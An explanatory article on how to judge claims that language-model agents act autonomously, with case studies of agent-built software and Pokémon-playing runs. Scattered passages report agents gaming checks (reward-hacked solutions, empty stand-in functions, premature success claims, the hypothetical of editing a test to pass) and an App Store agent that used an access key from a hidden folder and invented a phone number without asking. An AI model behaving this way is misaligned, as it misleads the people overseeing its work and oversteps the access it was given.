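# How close language-model agents are to acting autonomously, and how to judge it from users' experiments

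## What an agent is and what "acting autonomously" can mean

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task with tools. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through web pages, and uses the results to choose its next action. An agent can open a broken program, change it and test the change, while a chatbot can only offer advice that the user then has to apply.

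Most of the products are recent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 24 first appeared, or gained major agent features, in 2024 or 2025. The best known include Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic; ChatGPT Agent, from OpenAI; and Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, from Perplexity.

People often publish accounts of giving an agent a job of many steps, and conclude either that agents now work on their own or that they plainly do not. Honest accounts can contradict each other, partly because neither "agent" nor "autonomous" has a settled meaning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition first among the reasons agents are hard to study. It also quotes a definition from the programmer Simon Willison that is good enough for most purposes: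 an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### The loop on one small task

Suppose a shop's invoicing program has 42 tests, small automatic checks that it gives the right answers. The owner tells an agent, "One of the tests is failing. Find out why and fix it." The agent might proceed as follows.

1. The software around the model sends it the owner's instruction and a description of the available tools: one reads a file, one edits a file, one runs a command.
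2. The model replies with a short plan (run the tests, find the fault, repair it, test again) and a request to run the tests. A language model only produces text, so the request is text too, in a fixed format. The software recognises it and runs the command.
3. The result comes back: 41 tests pass, and the test for a 10 per cent discount on a price of 200 expected 180 but got 190. The software adds this to the conversation and calls the model again.
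4. The model requests the file that works out discounts. One line in it subtracts the figure 10 from the price instead of 10 per cent of the price.
5. The model requests a correction to that line, and the software changes the file.
6. The model requests the tests once more. All 42 pass.
7. The model writes a closing message and requests no further tool. The software treats that as the end and returns control to the owner.

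The *model* is the language model. The *scaffold*, which many developers call the "harness", is the software that runs the loop, keeps the notes and supplies the *tools*. Anthropic calls Claude the model and Claude Code the harness, so a report that names only the model leaves out part of the system that did the work. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop, and the *log* is its full record, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. An *intervention* is anything a person does during a run that changes what the agent does or gets it past an obstacle. It would have been an intervention if the owner had typed "look in the discount file" after step 3, or supplied a missing password.

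A run can also stop before the job is finished, because the agent asks the user a question, the user interrupts it, or it reaches a limit in the scaffold. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes advice from Anthropic that mentions a maximum number of iterations as a common limit. Even when the run ends normally, as in step 7, it ends on the model's own assessment that the job is complete. Here the passing tests are some evidence that the assessment is right, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes such checking as a phase of the loop, after gathering context and taking action. But the model could also have edited the test to expect 190, and then all 42 tests would have passed while the shop continued to overcharge its customers.

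What makes this an agent, on the stricter use of the word, is that nobody fixed the order of the steps beforehand. A programmer could have written a script that always runs the tests, always sends the failing file to a model and always applies the model's answer. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* classes a system with such predefined paths as a workflow, and keeps "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and adapts to intermediate results. Plenty of people call both kinds agents, as Anthropic found among its own customers. (Verbs like "choose" and "decide" come easily in this field. Staufer and colleagues use them as shorthand for computation, with no suggestion of consciousness or human-like intention, and that seems the right way to read them.)

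### Four things people mean by autonomy

The simplest meaning of autonomy is running time, or how long the agent keeps working without a person. This meaning comes from robotics, where autonomy broadly means operating for a long period without a human operator (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*). For Claude Code, Anthropic measures the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, whether it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted. The company rightly calls this an imperfect proxy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner and so looks less autonomous, and a scaffold that splits the job among several agents working in parallel has the same effect. The measure also counts time an agent spends stuck repeating a useless search, which makes the agent look more autonomous.

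Others have in mind how hard the task is, which they measure by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The research organisation METR uses this measure of difficulty in its time horizon. If a competent programmer would need ten minutes to fix the discount bug, it is a ten-minute task, whether the agent takes forty seconds or half an hour. Readers often confuse this human working time with the agent's running time, since both are given in minutes and hours.

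A third sense concerns how much the agent decides for itself, including how to break the goal into subgoals, how to deal with obstacles and when the work is complete. "Change this line so that it subtracts 10 per cent of the price" leaves it almost nothing to decide. "Fix the failing test" requires it to diagnose the problem, and "keep the invoicing program free of errors" also lets it choose what to work on. Agents also differ in how they handle obstacles. Feng and colleagues describe a research agent that finds an article behind a paywall. In one design it notifies the user, who decides what to do, and in another it skips the article and continues. Staufer and colleagues count a product as an agent in their survey only if it can pursue a high-level objective, such as "make money", through subgoals. In practice, they require that it can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step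 instructions. This is a low threshold, which the discount repair meets with four calls.

Finally, the user decides how much freedom to grant the agent: which tools and accounts it may use, and which actions need permission first. This freedom can change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required the user to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of the company's plans would start in a mode without those prompts. In this mode, an automatic classifier examines each tool call and blocks those it rates as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says the change lets the agent work for longer stretches, so someone who compared two runs only by their length could mistake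 a new default setting for a better model.

An agent can rate high in one of these senses and low in another. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs continuously in the background of an application and does huge numbers of sums without supervision. It runs for a very long time, but each task would take a person only a few seconds, and it has almost nothing to decide. It is free in that no one checks its actions, but limited in that it can take only one kind of action. By contrast, a strong programming agent whose user insists on approving every command may repair a fault that would take an engineer two days, yet never run alone for more than a minute.

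So the sentence "the agent worked on its own for six hours" settles the running time and leaves the other three matters open.

Sources differ on whether autonomy belongs to an agent's design or to a particular deployment. Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision by the developer, separate from the agent's capability, about how far the design lets the agent operate without its user. Anthropic treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, produced jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design. Anthropic's view is better suited to judging users' experiments, because runs of the same product on the same task will differ in autonomy if one user reads each command before approving it and another clicks "yes" without looking. Feng and colleagues, however, offer the more useful scale.

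### A scale built on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. In their running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. The last column lists systems that they placed at each level in June 2025.

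| Level | User's role | What the user still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single pieces of it, such as a summary | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's output, can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan, supplies preferences and expertise, asks for changes | Gemini Deep Research |
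| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, signs off on consequential actions | Devin, a programming agent |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | Voyager, a research system that plays Minecraft |

(OpenAI's product called Operator sits, confusingly, one level above the role called operator.)

Staufer and colleagues later applied the scale to products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and most of them covered a range of levels. Claude Code ranged from L1 to L4, because it behaved much like a chatbot in planning mode but took many steps without asking when automatic approval was on. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4 and stopped for the user's consent before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Perplexity's Comet was rated L4 to L5 because users had little opportunity to steer it between giving it a task and its finishing. These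 ratings come from public documents and demonstrations, not from tests of the agents, and they predate Claude Code's new default. Since the same product can operate at different levels, a report has to give the settings and say what the user did.

The scale measures the user's role rather than the agent's skill, so Comet ranks at the top because the user can do little to intervene, regardless of the quality of its work. This distinction causes the most confusion in claims about "full" autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and rival scales, reports the view that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, while Staufer and colleagues rate several products as high as L5, which Feng and colleagues describe as fully autonomous. They probably disagree because they define full autonomy differently. One scale in the compendium reserves the term for a system that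 can perform *all* tasks without oversight, whereas L5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand, which may be trivial.

Feng and colleagues suggest tying an agent's level to its performance through an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a threshold for success and first runs the agent without help. If it falls short, a standby user may grant or refuse approvals in the next round, then give advice in the one after, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The help it needed determines its level. This is laborious, since placing an agent at the bottom of the scale takes five rounds. But it measures the least human involvement the agent needs to do the job, which is close to what most people want to know when they ask whether an agent can work on its own.

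### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about how autonomously agents can act comes from five kinds of study. In an informal experiment, a user, journalist or researcher tries an agent on one or a few tasks without a fixed protocol or a comparison group. This can show that the agent completed a task at least once and how it went wrong, but not how often it would succeed or fail in those ways. An open-world evaluation also uses one or a few long, realistic tasks, but the testers document the set-up and judge the outcome by reading the log and what the agent produced. It can show why a run succeeded or failed, but is still too small to give a reliable success rate.

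A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that testers run the same way on many models. It gives success rates and fair comparisons, but mostly for tasks that a program can score. Because the agent usually works alone, a benchmark shows little about how much help people would have to give it in practice. Records of use, such as Anthropic's study of its own customers' sessions, show what people hand over to agents and how often they step in. They don't show what the agent could have done with more freedom, and they seldom show whether the result was good. A controlled trial randomly assigns which people or tasks get an agent, so it can show what difference the agent makes, but only for the tasks, people and model in the trial. That model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

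## Stating what an experiment is meant to show

The first step in judging any report is to restate it as a claim that could turn out to be false. Such a claim has four parts: the task, the success condition, the help allowed and the budget.

The owner of the invoicing program might tell a friend that "the agent fixed our software". Stated in four parts, the claim is that the agent, given the program and one failing test (task), gets all 42 tests to pass without editing any of them (success condition), with no further message from the owner (help), within ten minutes and for less than a dollar (budget). A sceptic can check this version. It rules out rewriting the test to make it pass, and it makes clear that the evidence concerns one bug in one program.

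In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) similarly ask anyone who tests agents on long, realistic tasks to specify what the test measures, record interventions and report the cost. Costs in the trials they surveyed ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars with no clear relation to difficulty, so readers can't infer the cost from the task. They also warn that when testers may help an agent past obstacles, it becomes harder to distinguish the agent's work from theirs, and headlines can overstate the agent's autonomy.

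The success condition should also make clear whether the claim is that an agent can do a task or that it usually does, since one success doesn't show how often it would succeed. The projects below are evidence only for the first claim.

Some reports give no success condition, so the reader has to supply one. The fairest choice is usually the least demanding condition that would still justify the headline.

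### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its engineer Wilson Lin's account of an experiment he had run. Lin reported that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and wrote the code in Rust. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* that more than six million people had viewed the post.

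Getting so many agents to cooperate took several attempts. At first all agents had the same role and claimed tasks in a shared file. They held their claims too long or forgot to release them, so twenty agents did the work of two or three, and they avoided the hard tasks. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes the design that finally worked. A root planner divides the user's instructions into tasks and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to subplanners, which do the same on a smaller scale. Workers each take one task, do it on their own copy of the code, and send a written report to the planner that requested it. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (FastRender is the browser), Lin told Willison (2026) in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with some 300 on each machine.

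The agents had several ways to check their work. The project folder contained the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. In the earlier stages, agents compared screenshots of their output with a reference image. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, also rejects many kinds of faulty code. But neither of Lin's articles gives a condition that the finished browser had to meet, such as a score on the standard conformance tests for browsers.

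Two days after the announcement, a blogger called embedding-shapes proposed judging the browser by whether it compiled and could display a trivial web page. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly either. On 19 January, Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed build instructions that Cursor had just added and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated where it should have appeared once. Willison was impressed, but he doesn't say whether the agents or Cursor's staff had repaired the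 code.

Lin later explained the broken builds. When his team required every commit to be free of errors, a single typing mistake could stall the whole system, so they let agents save faulty work and relied on other agents to fix it soon afterwards. This weakens the finding about the 100 commits, because at the system's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits are six minutes of work, though the last ones may have come more slowly. But it doesn't excuse the release. Lin himself thinks such a system needs a separate clean version with a final round of repairs, and the version that embedding-shapes downloaded evidently hadn't been through that round.

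"From scratch" also needs qualifying. The agents used Taffy, an existing library that handles part of page layout, and QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. They had also switched off JavaScript in the browser while they worked on their own engine. Lin blames his instructions, which didn't specify which parts the agents had to write themselves. He says a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected this.

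As for the quality of the code, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5 per cent of the systems the firm sees. The firm sells the tool that produced the rating, which is a reason for some caution, but other criticism points the same way. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* relays the view of Oliver Medhurst that the project was a fair demonstration but not a good browser engine, since two open-source engines, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. (Published counts for FastRender range from one million lines to over three million.)

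The experiment supports a narrower claim. A large group of agents, given the web standards and instructions that Lin's team revised between runs, produced a browser that displays real pages legibly, but with obvious faults and no working JavaScript. It did so only after someone or something had repaired the build. People could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. The longest run took about a week, in a project of about three weeks. The cost is unknown, but Software Improvement Group relays an estimate of several million dollars at list prices.

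The help and the budget matter a great deal here, as the blogger embedding-shapes went on to demonstrate. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a 20,000-line browser that displays HTML and CSS and uses no outside Rust libraries. "AI built a browser" fits both projects, but Cursor's is evidence about what agents do without steering, while the smaller one shows what a person can do with an agent.

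### Carlini's C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his agents a task with a much clearer success condition. He explained in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) that he wanted a new compiler for the programming language C, written in Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and anyone can check whether a computer starts with it.

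His set-up was simpler than Cursor's and had no planner. Sixteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in isolated copies of the project without internet access, and a short script restarted each agent whenever it stopped. An agent claimed a task by writing a small lock file named after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Locks had failed at Cursor, perhaps because its agents shared one file, though the two projects also differed in model and number of agents.

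Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. An agent will work on whatever the tests reward, so he thinks they have to be nearly perfect, or the agent will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. While separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

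He got them moving again with GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference:

1. A new test script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault did not lie in the agents' share of the files.
3. If it failed, the script gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault.
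4. Agents could now look for different bugs in different files at the same time.

The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

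Carlini lists the exceptions. On x86, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit start-up code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part, which Carlini calls cheating. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler's output is less efficient with all optimisations on than GCC's is with all of them off. When he pushed the agents to remove such limits, new features and fixes kept breaking existing features.

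Outsiders judged the compiler more favorably than the browser. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, relays a review by Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler system LLVM and the language Swift, who was generally impressed by the code.

The four-part claim is therefore strong but needs its exceptions: sixteen agents wrote a C compiler that builds a bootable Linux, with GCC's help on x86, in two weeks and for $20,000 of model use. Carlini's help is harder to state. He didn't direct the agents from task to task, but he watched for their mistakes and wrote new tests in response. Near the end he also added automatic checks to stop them from breaking code that already worked. These were interventions by the definition used here, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time.

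### Which conclusions the two projects support

People could draw at least three conclusions from these projects: that agents can work productively for days, that they can meet a precise specification, and that they can deliver software others can rely on.

Both projects are good evidence that agents can work productively for days. The compiler went from nothing to building Linux in two weeks. Lin reports that one later run on the browser turned badly broken code into working code within a few days. But the whole system sustained this work more than any one agent did. Even if all sixteen of Carlini's agents had run around the clock for two weeks, their sessions would have averaged under three hours, and each new session had to learn the state of the project from notes and files. In early attempts, Lin used a single agent and kept prompting it to "keep going", but the model lost track of the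 work and repeatedly declared success too soon.

The evidence that agents can meet a precise specification comes almost entirely from the compiler. Its test suites and the kernel fixed in advance what counted as correct. The agents satisfied most of it, and Carlini could name exactly where they failed. The browser's agents had detailed standards to read, but no published score shows how much of them they implemented. Lin found that telling agents to implement the standards was too vague, and that they worked at length on obscure features that web pages rarely use. Even with a long specification, agents need to know which parts matter most and have a way to check that they have implemented them.

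Neither project shows that agents can deliver software others can rely on, and neither Lin nor Carlini says it does. Lin never intended the browser for outside use, and Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Carlini writes that his compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, worries that programmers may release software they have never checked themselves. He warns that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, which it rarely is. Still, these were research projects, so their faults are weak evidence that agents couldn't produce dependable software if that were the goal.

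### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, did set out to produce software for other people to use. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. He originally wrote it in Zig, which leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

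His claim is easy to state because the task had a built-in success condition. The new program had to behave like the old one and pass Bun's entire existing test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor, with no test deleted or skipped. The suite has more than 60,000 tests on Linux alone. The budget was about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers. The only help came from one engineer, who supervised throughout.

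Sumner's supervision was substantial. He began with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which became a written guide for the agents, and then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. The main work ran as about 50 workflows, loops in which each agent had a fixed part. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents ran at once. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output for problems and had Claude change the loops when he found any. For example, when agents began to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, he gave the reviewing agents a new rule, and the stand-ins stopped within a few hours. Much of this is closer to what Anthropic strictly calls a workflow than to an agent directing its own process.

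### Why an existing program and its tests help so much

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do what the agents did in 11 days. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that agents can do any year-long project that quickly, because Bun's old code and tests had already removed most of the difficulty of handing over a large project.

Sumner's agents could take the design from the old code. For every file they had a working version that showed what the new one must do, so Sumner did not have to write a specification, and he or a reviewing agent could compare the two versions side by side. Lin's agents had no working version to follow, and for the first version of their browser they chose a structure that could not be extended into a full browser.

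The agents learned from the tests what remained to be done. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun itself is in. The translation took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code worked at that point. Most of the remaining time went on fixing faults that software could list automatically: first about 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, then 972 files of failing tests, which fell to 23 in two days. Each error was a small job with a clear end, so dozens of agents could take one each. Using GCC had likewise made it possible to split one enormous task into many small ones for Carlini's agents.

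Programmers expected something like this. Willison had predicted that ready-made conformance tests would be "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI, and he highlighted a point from Lattner's review that rewriting and translating programs is becoming natural work for AI. In the article that described the browser, Lin also reported that agents had spent over three weeks moving part of Cursor's own code from one web framework to another. The new code passed the company's automatic tests, but he said it still needed careful review.

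Tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check, and Bun's missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder number that an agent left in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Another came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. In Rust, the line is removed from the version that users receive, along with a step that the program needed, so web pages under development sometimes failed to update in that version, though the version for developers worked perfectly.

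So far the port seems to have held up well in use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner reports that it starts 10 per cent faster on Linux and that "barely anyone noticed" any other change. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. The cloud service Prisma Compute also launched a public test version on the port, after its engineers had tested it on memory leaks and connection failures they had in the old Bun. After the merge, Sumner's team put the port through 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous automatic testing, and people review the fixes that the testing proposes. This is much better evidence of dependable software than there is for the browser or the compiler, but the agents had an expert in charge and an old program to copy. The evidence was also early, because on 19 July, as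 Willison noted, the Rust version was in Bun's preview channel but not yet in a regular release.

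## Counting the human help

Agents wrote the code in Sumner's, Carlini's and Lin's experiments, but all three people helped along the way. The phrase "without human intervention" covers only what people do while an agent is running, and a lot of help comes before or after that. To judge how much of a result is due to the agent, a reader can list the human help in six categories: set-up, task-specific tools and notes, interventions during the run, accounts and permissions, the decision to stop or restart, and the final check.

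Set-up is the work people do before the first instruction, such as installing the scaffold, configuring the computer and trying everything out. If that takes an expert a day, a claim that the agent did the task alone should also say that an expert prepared the machine. This matters less if the set-up is reused, since someone who wants a thousand results has to do it only once.

Tools and notes made for a task can contain part of the solution, as Sumner's guide to translating Zig into Rust did. One test is whether they would be useful for a different task. A tool for running commands would be, but a map of a maze wouldn't. An agent that gets through the maze with the map shows only that it can follow a route it was given.

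The kind of human intervention matters more than the number. Restarting a crashed program adds nothing to the solution, but typing "look in the discount file" supplies the diagnosis. Readers can't learn much from a count, such as the average per session that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, until they know what the people did.

Accounts and permissions are easy to overlook. An agent that publishes or buys something usually acts in the name of a person who has passed the identity checks and attached a payment card. Its success shows that it can use that person's access, but not that it could have obtained the access itself. Recording what access an agent had can also count in its favour, because an agent that stops when it lacks a password might still be able to do the job.

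Someone also has to notice when a run has gone wrong. A script restarted Carlini's agents, which took no judgement. But a person who decides to abandon a run and begin again, or decides that the work is good enough, is doing something an autonomous agent would have to do itself. The same is true of the final check. If a person finds the faults and has them repaired before anyone else sees the product, the claim can only be that the agent produces drafts that a competent person can correct.

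Published accounts seldom separate these entries. Kapoor and colleagues label the human role in each of the ten trials in their survey, and they label five "setup-only", including Cursor's browser and Claude Plays Pokémon. That may be fair for a single run, but in both of these cases people kept contributing to the result between runs. Lin changed his instructions, and the developer of Claude Plays Pokémon has repeatedly changed the software around the model.

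### An app for the iPhone

Kapoor and colleagues recorded most of these entries in the first experiment of CRUX, their project for running open-world evaluations. They told an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle everything around the code: signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires and Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and keep a task going for days. The run would count as a success if the app appeared in the store.

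In April 2026 the team reported that it had. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put the privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

| Entry | What people did |
|---|---|
| Set-up | Carried out two dry runs that stopped short of submission; spent about eight person-hours and $50 of model use on configuring the computer, the logging and the accounts |
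| Task-specific tools and notes | Wrote the instructions; added a helper agent that checked the output and woke the main agent every five minutes |
| Interventions | Stepped in five times, once avoidably |
| Accounts and permissions | Gave the agent full control of a virtual Mac, with Apple Developer, GitHub and Gmail accounts |
| Stop or restart | Looked for stalls once a day; restarted OpenClaw after a crash |
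| Final check | Approved the release, as Apple's rules require; read the logs afterwards |

Four of the five interventions involved Apple's rules or the software. Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those confirming a login with a second device, so a person had to handle them. A person also had to log in to the developer account, restart OpenClaw and approve the release.

The avoidable intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details. The agent searched its memory but, instead of trying to log in, found an access key in a hidden folder that let it continue. Kapoor and colleagues class this as a failure of memory rather than ability, since the agent recovered after a prompt. That distinction is less reassuring to someone who wants to leave an agent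 alone for ten days, because the agent might have stayed stuck without the prompt.

A worse error doesn't appear among the interventions. Apple's form required a telephone number, and the agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction, without asking the team. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team only discovered the number later, in the logs. Kapoor and colleagues explain that they had told the agent they would judge it on how often it received unnecessary help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. So a low count of interventions can mean that the agent needed little help, or that it guessed when it should have asked.

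Writing and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. Nearly all the rest went on checking for Apple's reply, which the agent did every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the old rate, ten days of waiting would have cost over $8,000. None of these figures includes the team's eight hours of set-up, which would cost far more than $25 at any professional's wage.

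The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors. Since Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment didn't test how the agent would have responded to a rejection. It does show that an agent with ready-made accounts, a computer prepared for the purpose, and one hint can get a very simple app through Apple's review.

### Why testers sometimes help on purpose

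Kapoor and colleagues helped the agent during the test because they wanted to find the upper limit of what it could do, and some obstacles have nothing to do with its ability. If the run had ended at a dialog that rejects all simulated clicks, the result would have reflected Apple's security rather than the agent's limits. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody has time to step in at such points, so an agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In a single long run, a person can clear the obstacle and see what the agent does next.

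The upper limit matters to the team because they want to give early warning. What an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be common, and Apple has to prepare before then. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. A spammer submitting thousands of apps would have to do the eight hours of set-up only once, so the need for human help would do little to stop them.

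It is hard to decide which obstacles are incidental. The team admits that blaming the crash on infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call, and an ordinary user's agent will run into the same crashes and login dialogs. I therefore think the run is good evidence for Apple that automated submission is close, but it also shows that users still can't leave the job unattended.

Human help can also determine whether an agent solves the central problem. In March 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. According to Kapoor and colleagues, who include Papailiopoulos, both agents failed when they worked alone, producing "reward-hacked" solutions that satisfied the measure of success without doing what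 it was meant to check. When people guided it, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained network could carry out multi-step computations that were not in its training data.

This is only one task, and the comparison doesn't show which piece of guidance made the difference. But it is much more informative than the guided run alone. That run showed that Claude Code can do this kind of research with help from a researcher who notices when a solution is a cheat, but anyone who saw only it could have concluded that Claude Code can do the research unaided. More testers should run a task both with and without guidance, especially since the second condition takes little extra work once the first is set up.

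### What the Pokémon scaffolds supplied

Task-specific tools are easiest to study in Pokémon, because different models have played the same few games with different scaffolds. In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, two versions of a 1990s children's game, the player navigates mazes, catches creatures and trains them to fight, collects eight badges and finally beats a champion. David Hershey of Anthropic started the livestream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI's intelligence* reports that independent developers then started streams for OpenAI's and Google's models, and that the companies later gave some support.

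The first model on Hershey's stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, spent about 80 hours stuck in one cave, while most children finish the whole game in around 25. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Blue* in May 2025, but the two models had different scaffolds, so this was not a clear victory for Google's model.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) argue in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the famous runs cannot be compared because they differ in games, scaffolds and measures. The table below combines their figures with three other accounts: *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*; and *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, about an experiment by the hobbyist qingze.

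| Model and date | Game | What the scaffold supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | *Red* | Text about the game's state, read from the console's memory; a navigation tool; a store of notes and a second copy of Claude to criticise them | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | *Blue* | A more elaborate scaffold than Claude's | Finished, in 406 hours |
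| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | *Red* | Highlighting of the squares the player can walk on; notes | Stuck in the last cave for months |
| Gemini, around March 2026 | *Blue* | No minimap or ready-made helpers for routes and puzzles, but the model could write its own route-finding programs | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | *Red* | A zoom tool, stored screenshots and longer button sequences; no critic | Finished |
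| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | *FireRed*, a remake | Screenshots only, with no maps or navigation aids, according to Anthropic | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | *FireRed* in Chinese | Screenshots, the model's own notes and summaries | First badge after 1,785 turns; qingze stopped the run at 2,000 |

Even step counts are hard to compare. GPT-5 finished its game in 6,470 steps, but one step can contain several button presses in one scaffold and a single press in another.

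Karten and colleagues set up a common test to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, using the opening part of *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first gym. Without a scaffold, leading models completed effectively none of it. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Scaffolds built for programming, including Claude Code, also lost track of where they were in the game. The researchers built a scaffold with a route-finding tool, a way to look up knowledge, and specialised subagents for battles and puzzles. With this scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

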